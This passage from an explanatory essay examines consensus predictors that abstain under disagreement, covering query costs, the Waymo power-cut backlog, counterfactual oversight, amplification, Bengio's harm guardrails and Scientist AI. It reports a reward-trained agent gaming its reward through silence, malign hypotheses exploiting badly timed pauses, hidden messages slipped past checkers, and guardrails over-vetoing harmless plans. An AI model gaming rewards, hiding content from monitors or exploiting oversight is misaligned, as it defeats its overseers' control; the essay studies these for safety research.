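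Training a language model to abstain may not make it better at choosing which answers to withhold, either. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such training with a simpler method, in which a system outside the model withholds answers. The training's apparent advantage came largely from better answers, not from better decisions about when to withhold them.

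An experiment by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues is closer to the derivation about exceptions. They had the language model Mixtral play a student and trained an agent to play the teacher. The agent received a reward when the student's replies sounded positive, but it had to stay close to what Mixtral would have written as the teacher. In the stricter version, the agent could commit fully to a pattern of behavior only if Mixtral gave that pattern a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000.

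The agent learned to say nothing for much of the conversation because an empty exchange earned a moderate reward every time. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Mixtral therefore seems to have assigned more probability to a simple, unnatural pattern than its training data justified, much as a universal prior does with short exceptions. However, Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian predictor, and silence is a simple behavior rather than a response to an unprecedented event.

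Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with a top set, because it is still an open question how to approximate one for a language model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues think a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses. A group of ten models would contain very few of the trillions of exceptions that α = 10⁻¹⁴ could admit. It would probably abstain far less often than the derivation predicts, but it might lack the one hypothesis whose disagreement would have prevented a catastrophic action.

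## What waiting for an answer costs

When a predictor abstains on a decision that matters, the consequences depend on the fallback. Someone has to pay for an answer, the user has to wait for it, and doing nothing in the meantime may be harmful. Sometimes nobody is available to answer.

### Price and delay

Suppose a program makes ten million decisions a day and abstains on 0.01% of them, which leaves 1,000 questions for people to answer. If each takes four minutes, ten people working eight hours can answer 1,200. At £30 an hour they cost £2,400 a day, or about a fortieth of a penny per decision. Specialists cost more, but the decisions that need them are usually worth more too. Paying an engineer £1,000 for a day's work is easy to justify if the question concerns a £10 million bridge.

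Delay does little harm when the work can wait. If a research program needs a chemist to choose which of two compounds to test next, it might wait a week for her reply, which is 0.4% of a five-year project. If it has a hundred such questions and she can answer them all in the same week, the total delay is still one week. But if each question depends on the previous answer, getting all hundred answers takes almost two years.

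A moving car has far less time. At 50 km/h it covers about 14 meters a second, so it travels about 140 meters during a ten-second wait for an answer. It has to act before the answer arrives, and stopping is not always safe.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

The theorems of Cohen and colleagues don't account for harm that could occur while waiting for an answer, because in their setup the demonstrator acts in the same step as the query. Kosoy's margin rule doesn't account for it either. When she proposed the rule in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, she assumed that asking the user can never make safe behavior unsafe, and added that this assumption "can and should be questioned".

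Waiting for an answer fails for a car on a railway crossing. It also fails for a program that controls a patient's drug supply, if stopping the supply is as dangerous as giving the wrong dose.

*Learning with catastrophes* judges a learning program by its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward if no catastrophe happens. A slow answer about a chemical compound reduces the reward, but a slow answer on a railway crossing increases the probability of catastrophe, which the consensus rule was supposed to keep low.

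If a pause at the right moment would cause the harm a malign hypothesis is aimed at, the hypothesis can also cause that harm just by disagreeing and triggering the pause. In that case, Cohen's argument that a malign hypothesis gains nothing by dissenting fails.

*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, which describes an early version of the consensus rule, acknowledges that predictors might disagree at an "inopportune time". The damage this could do depends on the fallback. Suppose the demonstrator is predictable and the worst possible pause costs £1,000. A thousand malign hypotheses could then cause at most £1 million of damage by dissenting, because each is eliminated after its first false prediction. A limit of one pause per malign hypothesis is much less reassuring if a single badly timed pause could kill someone.

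### Too many questions at once

Now suppose an unprecedented event raises the program's abstention rate to 1% for a day.

| | Ordinary day | Day of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10 million | 10 million |
| Abstention rate | 0.01% | 1% |
| Questions | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| People needed to answer them that day | 9 | 834 |
| Time ten people would need | Less than a day | 83 days |

Even 83 days is optimistic, because it assumes no new questions arrive. If the rate of new questions returns to normal the next morning, the ten people start with a backlog of 98,800 and have spare capacity for only 200 questions a day, so clearing the backlog takes 494 days.

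Chance variation would almost never overwhelm them. If each decision had an independent 0.01% chance of causing an abstention, the daily total would exceed 1,200 less than once in a million years. But a single event could overwhelm them by making many decisions unfamiliar at once.

This would barely show in a long-run average, because one such day in ten years raises the average abstention rate from 0.01% to about 0.0103%. Even a query rate that goes to zero in the long run, like the one in the theorem of Plaut and colleagues, is compatible with an occasional day like this.

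The staff can take urgent questions first. If 1% of the 100,000 questions are urgent, the staff can answer all 1,000 the same day, provided they can identify them quickly. Many of the questions may also share a cause. If 200 distinct disagreements account for all 100,000 abstentions, and every copy of the program learns from each answer, ten people can resolve them in 80 minutes. Sharing answers helps less when exception hypotheses each depart from the truth at a different step.

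### The San Francisco power cut

The driverless taxi company Waymo had a similar problem on December 20, 2025. Its cars sometimes request confirmation before acting, but they don't run a consensus rule, so the case is only an analogy.

A power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car occasionally requests a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog delayed some responses, which added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with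 hazard lights flashing.

Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Its account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so we can't calculate anything like an abstention rate.

Counting unanswered requests would also leave out how the robotaxis affected each other. Stanford CIS, a research center on technology and law, points out that some were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This could be difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

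Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power failure also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's account attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention the networks. But an event that disrupts communications could both create more questions and make them harder to answer. Axios warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could obstruct the streets in an earthquake, flood or fire.

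Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked during smaller outages. It announced a fleet-wide software update that would give cars more information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

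Such an update could make a consensus predictor abstain less often in two ways. It could add the information that the whole district has lost power, which might settle the disagreement about a dark signal and make the predictor more useful without making it less cautious. It could also let the predictor proceed despite the same disagreement, which would amount to raising α. Waymo emphasizes the extra information in its announcement, but also says it is refining the checks to suit its current scale, which may mean accepting more uncertainty.

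### Reviewing a random sample

Christiano proposed a form of supervision that needs far fewer people. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes how it works.

1. Whenever the system needs human feedback on a decision, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
2. If the coin comes up heads, the system consults a person, who may reply long after the decision.
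3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction immediately.

The loop is counterfactual because the system nearly always acts on a prediction of what people would advise, without asking them. If it made ten million decisions a day, people would review about 100. At four minutes each, that is less than a day's work for one person. An emergency would not increase that number unless the system had to make more decisions. Reviewers could also spend hours on a hard case, so the system would learn to predict their considered judgment rather than a hurried reaction.

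The sample of decisions that people review has to be random. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that if the system can't predict which decisions people will review, the reviewed decisions can't differ noticeably from the rest. Good performance on the sample is therefore evidence of good performance overall.

But the system then has only a prediction of the person's answer, which may be wrong. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* calculates that if people review 1% of decisions, the system can be expected to make 99 bad decisions before another receives negative feedback. At 0.001%, it would make about 100,000, and a decision that arises only once would have a one in 100,000 chance of review. Even then, the feedback may arrive too late.

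That can be acceptable when each mistake does little damage. *Low stakes alignment* defines a low-stakes setting as one where AI systems can do little total damage, relative to the value at stake, before developers can retrain them. The total depends on how much damage one decision can do and how many decisions the systems make before retraining. If a bad decision costs at most £1 and retraining takes effect after 100,000 decisions, the company risks about £100,000. If one decision could bankrupt the company, a random sample offers almost no protection.

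Christiano's method therefore avoids delay by giving up the consensus rule's main protection, which is getting a real answer before acting on a disputed prediction. Most of its reviews also go to undisputed decisions. *Active learning for opaque predictors* asks whether the system could find the few situations where a malign hypothesis disagrees and get feedback on one of them before the hypothesis has influenced many decisions.

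### If every careful system stops

Christiano raised a larger version of the shortage problem in reply to Kosoy's margin rule. He asked whether waiting is safe, or whether there might be a correlated failure in which "all the aligned systems block simultaneously".

Waymo could take its cars off the road while other vehicles kept moving. If cautious systems also ran the power grid, hospitals and communications, a pause in one could worsen the problems in the others. The people needed to answer the systems' questions might be unable to reach them. Any systems that didn't wait, including badly aligned ones, would keep acting in the meantime.

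Systems from different companies could stop at the same time even without sharing any software, because an event that none of them had seen before could cause disagreement within each of them. Using different models might help if some had learned from relevant experience, but would do little otherwise.

Kosoy replied that people could delegate this problem to AI. They would start with one AI project that researched how to organize the world, instead of with trillions of robots under counterfactual oversight. She expected the project to find a better solution than people could.

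Her proposal would remove much of the time pressure. One research project has fewer urgent decisions than trillions of robots, and if the predictor abstains, the project's staff can usually spend a week on the answer. Before anyone deploys the robots, the staff could also work out which systems need safe defaults and which should never depend on the same people for help.

The proposal relies on the project coming early enough and on other developers following its advice. Competitors who don't wait might refuse to follow it. The project would also have to complete a very new task while its own hypotheses disagreed. Kosoy's reply makes those disagreements less dangerous, but it doesn't show that the project could resolve them.

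### Asking before the emergency

*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* offers a partial solution to disagreements that come at bad times. The system tries to predict which questions will arise, finds one that its predictors disagree about, and asks it in advance. In San Francisco, for example, staff could have considered before the power cut what the cars should do if hundreds of signals failed together. With an answer already prepared, the cars would not have needed a free operator during the cut.

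The search for questions must be fairly weak. It should not examine the predictors' internal workings or search through a huge number of possibilities, because a malign predictor could use a powerful search to show a person a carefully designed, harmful question. A weak search will miss some disagreements, so the system still needs a fallback for emergencies.

Advance answers can also be wrong for the situation that arises. A plan for a power cut may assume the phones still work. If the recorded question includes that assumption, the predictor can treat a power cut without phones as a different case and abstain. Otherwise, the hypotheses may all predict following the plan even though the demonstrator would have changed it.

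Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators should require proof that it would handle an earthquake properly. For a consensus predictor, that proof should cover earthquakes in which nobody can answer its queries.

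## Getting new work done under the rule

A designer who wants more answers from a consensus predictor can raise α. The rule's proponents would rather keep α fixed and change what the predictor is asked to do. They suggest splitting a new task into familiar steps, letting a program check the result, or having the predictor abstain only when an action might do harm.

### Familiar steps

The first vaccine against a disease is new, but the researcher who develops it spends most of her time on ordinary tasks, such as reading papers, running standard tests and deciding which samples to discard. A program that imitates her predicts what she would do next, given the results so far. Thousands of these predictions lead to the vaccine, so the program never has to predict the vaccine itself. Similarly, Rivest and Sloan's learner could answer questions about new combinations of tax facts because it had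 already learned the parts.

Even rare abstentions add up over a long task. If a predictor has an independent 0.1% chance of abstaining at each step, its chance of finishing a 1,000-step task without a query is only about 37% (0.999^1,000). The table gives this chance for other cases.

| Abstention rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
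| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

These figures matter most when nobody is available to answer the predictor's queries. When someone is, the 1,000-step task needs one query on average. If each step would take that person ten minutes, the predictor saves her about 167 hours of work, and she answers one question. Real abstentions would probably cluster in the unfamiliar part of a project, so one project might need no help and another might need fifty answers in its first week.

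Frequent abstention also weakens the safety guarantee. At each step, Cohen and colleagues' imitator is at most (1 + the query probability) times as likely to take an action as the demonstrator, and these factors multiply over a task. With a query probability of 0.1% at each of 1,000 steps, any outcome is at most 2.7 times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator did the work. With 1%, the limit is about 21,000 times, so the guarantee offers little protection unless the outcome was extremely unlikely to begin with.

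### The safety case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had that control. A program that gained control and accepted extinction would be imitating humans extremely poorly, and training pushes it to imitate them well.

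Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite view. One is Christiano's argument about simulated universes, in which intelligent beings broadcast data that match ours and insert well-timed mistakes. Cohen and Hutter point out that these beings would have to pick our world from some distribution over important and exploitable worlds. A hypothesis that samples directly from that distribution, without the beings, would explain the same data and should be simpler.

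This bears on the dispute over ε/δ, because there would then be an honest hypothesis shorter than malign hypotheses of this kind. But it assumes that the distribution has a short description that leaves out the beings who choose it. As in Christiano's earlier point about subroutines, the shortest way to specify the distribution might be a program that simulates those beings.

Another of the six arguments, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that an imitator might pursue X by superhuman means if "achieves X in the best possible way" describes some human actions more simply than "achieves X as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to fit all its data, and that a model that copies a person in most contexts but optimizes in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome".

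That cumbersome model is an exception hypothesis. An ordinary imitator can be reasonably safe as long as such models have little weight. A consensus predictor with a very small α may still include them in its top set, so each can trigger a query when its special context arrives.

If Cohen and Hutter are right, their argument for imitation is also a reason to drop the consensus rule, since ordinary imitation would already avoid the worst outcome. But their argument covers only extinction, so it doesn't rule out an imitator that empties a company's reserve account. It also applies only to a program that simply imitates. Cohen's work with Bengio on reward-seeking agents shows that if something else chooses a program's actions, the program can do very inhuman things while still counting as close to an imitator.

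### Iterated amplification

Some tasks would take one researcher several lifetimes. Iterated amplification, another of Christiano's proposals, combines many imitated workers.

1. A program learns to imitate a person who spends an hour on a question.
2. The person takes ten copies of the program as helpers, splits a harder question among them and combines their answers.
3. A second program learns to imitate the person and helpers together.
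4. The person takes ten copies of the second program as helpers, and the process repeats.

The first program stands in for one hour of human work, the second for 11 hours and the third for 111. The seventh stands in for 1,111,111 hours, which is more than 500 years of work at 2,000 hours a year, or about 14 forty-year careers.

A critic in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* objected that limiting drift in one round of imitation does not stop the system from drifting further in each later round. Cohen thought the bounds "should chain together" but "would definitely grow".

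Suppose that copying any one person's contribution can make an outcome more likely by at most one part in a million. In the worst case, these factors multiply across everyone in the tree of helpers. With the fourth program, which stands in for 1,111 hours, an outcome could be up to 1.001 times as likely as with real people throughout. The limit rises to about 3 times for the seventh program and about 67,000 times for the eighth.

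Kosoy did not consider this a lethal problem. In her view, amplification only extends the period of imitation, so designers can make the learner correspondingly more cautious, and "there is a cost, but it's bounded". Estimates of its size differ widely. Reducing α tenfold would have added about 7% to the queries in the travel agency, but it multiplies the general bound by 1,000.

Christiano's rougher estimate was that, for a tree of N contributions, the excess risk in each may have to be as low as 1/N, and the number of queries should grow at least in proportion to N. Cohen doubted that either requirement could be relaxed much. If we ignore constants, the seventh program would then need about a million queries to replace a million hours of work. It would save little labor on its first task, so the savings would have to come from reusing it.

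Kosoy raised two further problems herself. The first is that after enough rounds, the team becomes too complex for any hypothesis to simulate exactly, so realizability fails. She hoped to handle this with infra-Bayesianism, her theory of learning when no hypothesis is exactly right. The second is that a program predicting a person's work far into the future might predict a future in which a hostile AI influences that work. Using many helpers for a short time avoids this, but only for tasks that people can divide into parallel parts.

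### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Splitting a task can reduce abstention by hiding which project each step belongs to, an effect that the step counts don't capture. When α is very small, every step of a new project can be easy to single out, because a short description such as "the first vaccine project" covers them all. A helper who sees only "How much of this salt dissolves in a liter of water?" can't tell which project the question belongs to. Hypotheses that predict differently only for vaccine projects therefore agree with the others on this question.

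But the missing context might have made the demonstrator refuse. Suppose the office manager can approve payments up to £10,000, and a £54,000 payment needs the board's consent. Six helpers each receive an invoice for £9,000. Each correctly predicts that she would approve it, so the full £54,000 is paid without the board's consent. If she had seen all six invoices together, she would have refused.

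Kosoy identified a related danger in rules that let different hypotheses determine different steps. The sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a harmless hypothesis. One hypothesis might predict that the manager pays a supplier on Monday and inspects the goods on Tuesday, and another that she inspects on Monday and pays on Tuesday. A program that follows the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday pays twice and never inspects the goods.

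The strict consensus rule prevents this mistake as long as the true hypothesis is in the top set and has access to the whole history, because the true hypothesis then has to allow every step. Kosoy's margin rule can give an answer that conflicts with the true hypothesis, so it needs a further assumption. She suggested assuming that any dangerous strategy is complex relative to the demonstrator, which would make it hard to reach accidentally by switching between simple hypotheses.

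Neither rule helps if the people being imitated are unsafe. One participant doubted that amplifying human imitations would work, because "humans have bad safety properties". Christiano thought even the ideal version of the method was probably not aligned.

### Results that a program can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a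 mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The example shows how a check can take the place of precedent, although Claude is not a consensus predictor. A predictor asked what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks like would have had no earlier proof to learn from, so its hypotheses would almost certainly have disagreed. But a computer can work out whether a particular file passes the checker, and nobody has to trust whatever produced the file.

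An unreliable source can therefore be very useful. If a model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, the checker discards the other 9,999 and the only loss is computing time. A malign model could withhold a proof, but a sound checker would reject any invalid one it produced. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that is far less work than reading 17 million lines.

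A checker covers only the property it tests. A file can contain a correct proof and also a secret message, for instance in the arbitrary choice of names. Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling to limit this kind of hidden content. They prove that the unsafe models can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits through one output, where R is the maximum number of attempts, though repeated outputs can leak more. With R = 10, the limit is about 3.5 bits, while the credit card numbers hidden in their test images took 67 bits.

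For many consequential decisions, no program can verify the right choice in advance. A program can't verify, for example, that emptying the reserve account will save the company or that evacuating a city is worth the disruption. The outcome may eventually show whether the decision was right, but by then a bad decision can't be discarded like a failed proof.

A vaccine is an intermediate case. A clinical trial can test it, but the trial takes years, and giving the first injection is itself an unprecedented decision that could hurt someone. The trial therefore helps determine whether the vaccine works, but not whether it is safe enough to try.

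### A veto for possible harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule for that second question. A separate agent suggests an action, and a guardrail (a program that can block actions) decides whether to allow it. The agent can be far more inventive than the guardrail, and nobody has to trust the agent's motives.

The guardrail uses the same top set of hypotheses as Cohen and colleagues' imitator. For each proposed action, it finds the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in the set and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a limit, C.

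The justification is a bound on the true risk:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in the top set.

If α is below 1% of the true hypothesis's prior weight, this holds for every action at every step with probability at least 99%. The true hypothesis is probably in the top set, and if it is, the highest estimate can't be lower than its estimate. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote might overrule that member, but the committee's most pessimistic estimate is never below the correct one.

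Here are two laboratory plans, with α = 0.1 and C = 1%.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Predicted yield of either plan | Chance of harm, plan A | Chance of harm, plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| H2 | 0.3 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| H3 | 0.1 | 80% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Weighted average | | 35% | 0.16% | 0.62% |
| Highest | | | 0.4% | 5% |

The hypotheses disagree widely about the yield, so a predictor that needed agreement on the outcome would abstain on both plans. The guardrail ignores the yield and allows plan A, because the chance of harm is at most 1% under every plausible hypothesis. It rejects plan B because the risk exceeds the limit under one hypothesis, H3, although the average risk is below the limit.

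This removes a large class of abstentions. Two hypotheses can differ about which compound a chemist would test first, how she would word her report, or whether the experiment will succeed, without blocking the work. Under the original rule, each of these differences would count as disagreement.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a standard problem in which a program repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine. Each of the ten arms had a known random string of ten zeros and ones, and the machine had a hidden string of the same length. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where both strings had a one. The 1,024 hypotheses about the hidden string had equal prior weight.

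If a single reward went above a set level, the machine exploded and the episode ended. That level was roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms were usually the most dangerous. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes.

With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action even when C was more permissive, and both explosions and rewards were rare. With α close to one, it seldom rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

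The theory guarantees little at those intermediate settings. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so an α of 0.001 is too large for any guarantee, and 99% confidence needs an α of about 0.00001. In practice, the highest estimate was at or above the true risk much more often than the theory guarantees, but this good overall record came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

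Risk also accumulates over steps. Even a guardrail with access to the true hypothesis allowed many explosions when C was 0.1, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a per-step limit of about 0.04% for 25 steps, or 0.001% for 1,000 steps.

This was a hard test of usefulness because the researchers deliberately put reward and safety in conflict and provided nobody to consult. Research should go better when the best options are not the most dangerous. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that the worst-case rule avoids the usual trade-off between reward and safety.

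### Why a new plan may still be vetoed

Exception hypotheses can predict harm as easily as odd behavior. One might match the true hypothesis everywhere except in predicting that the first vaccine project ends in disaster. If α is small enough that the top set includes this hypothesis, the guardrail would reject the project, and probably many steps within it, for the same reason that the imitator would query.

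When α is very small, looking only at harm may prevent few abstentions on unprecedented plans. It helps much more after long training has made a larger α reasonable, because only the shortest exceptions are then left in the top set, and most of the remaining disagreements may be about taste or method.

A veto can also last much longer than a query. When an imitator queries the demonstrator, the answer counts against every hypothesis that predicted something else. When the guardrail blocks the vaccine project, nothing happens that could show whether the project was dangerous, so the hypothesis that predicted disaster keeps its weight and the guardrail blocks the next attempt too.

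Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple hypotheses may treat harmless actions as harmful however much data the guardrail has, and nobody has yet bounded how much this would hamper the agent. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behavior. If the mentor runs the vaccine project and no disaster follows, the exception loses its weight, but this requires a person to do the new task before the agent can.

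The same caution helps when the definition of harm is uncertain. One hypothesis might count harm when it happens and another only when someone records it. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, so past data can't separate them. With a small enough α, both stay in the top set, and the guardrail can block a plan to tamper with the records before anyone has tried it.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying this idea to a whole AI system. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would generate theories that explain its data and give probabilities for answers to questions, without pursuing goals. It could help people design experiments, and it could act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the harm their actions might cause.

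LawZero, a nonprofit led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing the system, which it describes as a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator". The generator can propose unusual ideas because the estimator, a separate component, judges them.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of the guardrail. A user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this figure, the system estimates that doing so has a 30% chance of causing harm, which is much too high, so it returns "noprediction". The system would abstain even if the hypotheses agreed completely about the chemistry.

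The guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent. Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of an antidote, and the patient has a 10% chance of dying if the system answers and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The system answers because silence is more dangerous. The basic consensus rule doesn't make this comparison, so the guardrail is an improvement for emergencies in which waiting does harm.

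*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that approximates the weighted average of its hypotheses. If the guardrail relies on that average, it would allow plan B in the table, which the worst-case rule would block. It should therefore abstain less, but a single pessimistic hypothesis can no longer block a plan on its own, even if it is the true one.

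Their safety case relies instead on how the predictor is trained. Developers would never reward it for the effects of its answers, so training would not directly select for a predictor that steers events. Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, and the second is the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share is one in a billion and training increases it at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small but do not measure them.

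For unprecedented plans, the proof's most important limitation is that safety is relative to what the data support. The proof does not establish whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognize a new hazard, and it does not cover harm from honest mistakes. A completely honest predictor can still assign a low risk to a danger that nobody has encountered.

According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That does not answer the usefulness objection, which is about how many questions the predictor will answer. Withholding an answer doesn't make the predictor less accurate, but it leaves the user without one. How often Scientist AI would withhold answers is unknown. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) still described training and evaluating its core components at scale as future work.

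### Building models that overlap

Another way to get more answers at the same level of caution is to build models that agree more often. Kalai and colleagues point out that models from different groups, trained by different methods, are less likely to share the same flaw but also tend to agree less. Giving one model several sets of safety instructions would make the versions agree more often, but a flaw in the model itself could affect all of them.

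Their main suggestion is to have the small, weak model do the writing. Larger models would give it hints, or would accept or reject the result. Developers could also train the large models to stay close to the small one while still meeting some quality standard.

The gatekeeper version could solve the problem of long outputs, because the gatekeepers would only have to agree on which reports are good, not on writing style. Suppose two gatekeepers each accept one in a million of the small model's reports, and each accepts 90% of what the other accepts, weighted by how likely the small model is to write it. The overlap among accepted reports is then 90%, whatever their length.

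Without the hints, finding such a report would take about a million attempts on average. But hints can bring back the original disagreement. If one large model's hint is a protein and another's is a virus, the small model will write two different vaccine proposals and the overlap will fall towards zero. The method can reconcile two ways of writing up the same idea, but only if more than one model produces that idea.

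## Whether a consensus predictor can keep up with a less cautious one

Even if designers reduce abstentions to a tolerable level, a rival system built without the consensus rule might still be more capable, because it learns from something better than one person, costs less to run or has more information.

### The demonstrator's ceiling

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the researcher Adam Shimi warned that people would abandon imitation because an imitator "cannot do much better than the demonstrator". An imitator can work faster than its demonstrator, and a company can run a thousand copies, but each copy makes the choices the demonstrator would make. Amplification, which combines many imitated workers, may raise this limit. For some problems there is nobody to imitate, because no person has solved them.

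Cohen agreed with Shimi and replied that the method covers only prediction, while an intelligent agent also has to plan what to do. Cohen's idealized planner considers every sequence of actions, uses the predictor to predict the possible results, and picks the sequence with the best average outcome. This calculation can't have aims of its own, so in theory malign hypotheses are a problem only for prediction. A designer could make the predictor safe first and then build a planner that uses it.

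Such an agent could surpass the people it learned from. For example, a program that has learned the rules of chess from beginners' games can beat those beginners by searching further ahead. The limit on performance therefore comes from imitation, and the consensus rule could be used without imitation.

But planning loses some of the advantages of imitation. An imitator can be bigger than the person it models, which makes the realizability assumption more plausible, whereas a planner's predictor has to model the world that contains it. Cohen thought this wasn't a major problem in theory, because the predictor could model only the world outside its own computer, on the condition that the computer keeps working as designed.

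A planner also tends to find its predictor's mistakes. Demski points out in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that a prior can be excellent for prediction and still be unsafe for choosing actions, because rare errors can be catastrophic when something selects for them. If one plan in a million looks very good only because of a prediction error, a search through ten million plans will find about ten of them. The consensus rule should catch many such errors, but it would do so by abstaining on the plans that look best.

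The safety case for imitation doesn't cover planners either. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They consider the risk of extinction from such agents serious enough to justify restricting them. Cohen's answer to Shimi therefore points towards a kind of system that Cohen considers much more dangerous. Cohen had used a similar approach to prediction in an earlier planning agent, but without proving finite error bounds like those for the imitator.

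Kosoy's own algorithms are also meant to outperform the person they learn from, called the advisor. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, she explains that they aim for nearly the best possible performance, which the advisor doesn't achieve. One relies on the advisor taking the best action with at least some minimum probability and never taking an unsafe one. The program can then learn which of the advisor's actions are best. If a task has 20 steps and the advisor picks the best action half the time, the advisor gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts, but a program that had learned to recognize the best actions could do so every time.

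This helps with tasks that people do inconsistently. On a task that needs a step the advisor would never think of, the assumption fails.

The assumption about safety is also demanding. Cohen asked about a trap that the advisor falls into one time in a billion. Kosoy confirmed that her original theorem would set no limit on the program's chance of falling into it, though she said extending it to sufficiently rare unsafe actions was straightforward. Cohen's imitator has at most a two-in-a-billion chance of falling into the trap at any one step, as long as the true hypothesis is in the top set.

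### The cost of running many hypotheses

Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time. Training a neural network is like searching for the most probable hypothesis, and using the network means running only that one. A consensus predictor has to run every hypothesis whose agreement it requires. Christiano estimated that this would multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ, the ratio that also appears in Kosoy's bound on queries. If each malign hypothesis has about as much weight as the true one, the ratio is roughly the number of malign hypotheses.

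With a ratio of 10, an answer that would otherwise cost a penny to compute costs about ten pence, still far less than the £2 for four minutes of someone's time at £30 an hour. With a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, the method is impossible. One prediction would take about 40 million years, even if each hypothesis took a millionth of a second to run and a billion processors shared the work.

The predictor has to run a malign hypothesis again for every prediction, even while the hypothesis predicts accurately and causes no queries. One query can eliminate it for good, but only after it disagrees with the other hypotheses.

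Some hypothesis classes have enough structure to avoid this. Khani and colleagues' program needed to compare only two hypotheses because its hypothesis class was linear. Demski accepts that such shortcuts exist for simple classes but expects them to be hard to find for deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

Without a shortcut, a designer might train many networks and require them to agree. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* estimates that using 100 networks would make the system 100 times slower. Demski suggests that if a training method produces a safe network 10% of the time, training about ten networks would give a high chance of getting a safe one. If it does so 0.01% of the time, the designer would need about 10,000.

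Ten independent runs, each with a 10% chance of success, have only a 65% chance of producing at least one safe network. Raising that to 99% takes 44 runs, or about 46,000 if each run's chance of success is 0.01%.

Demski also doubts that the runs are independent. If "10%" means a 10% chance that the method always works and a 90% chance that it never does, a thousand networks are no safer than one.

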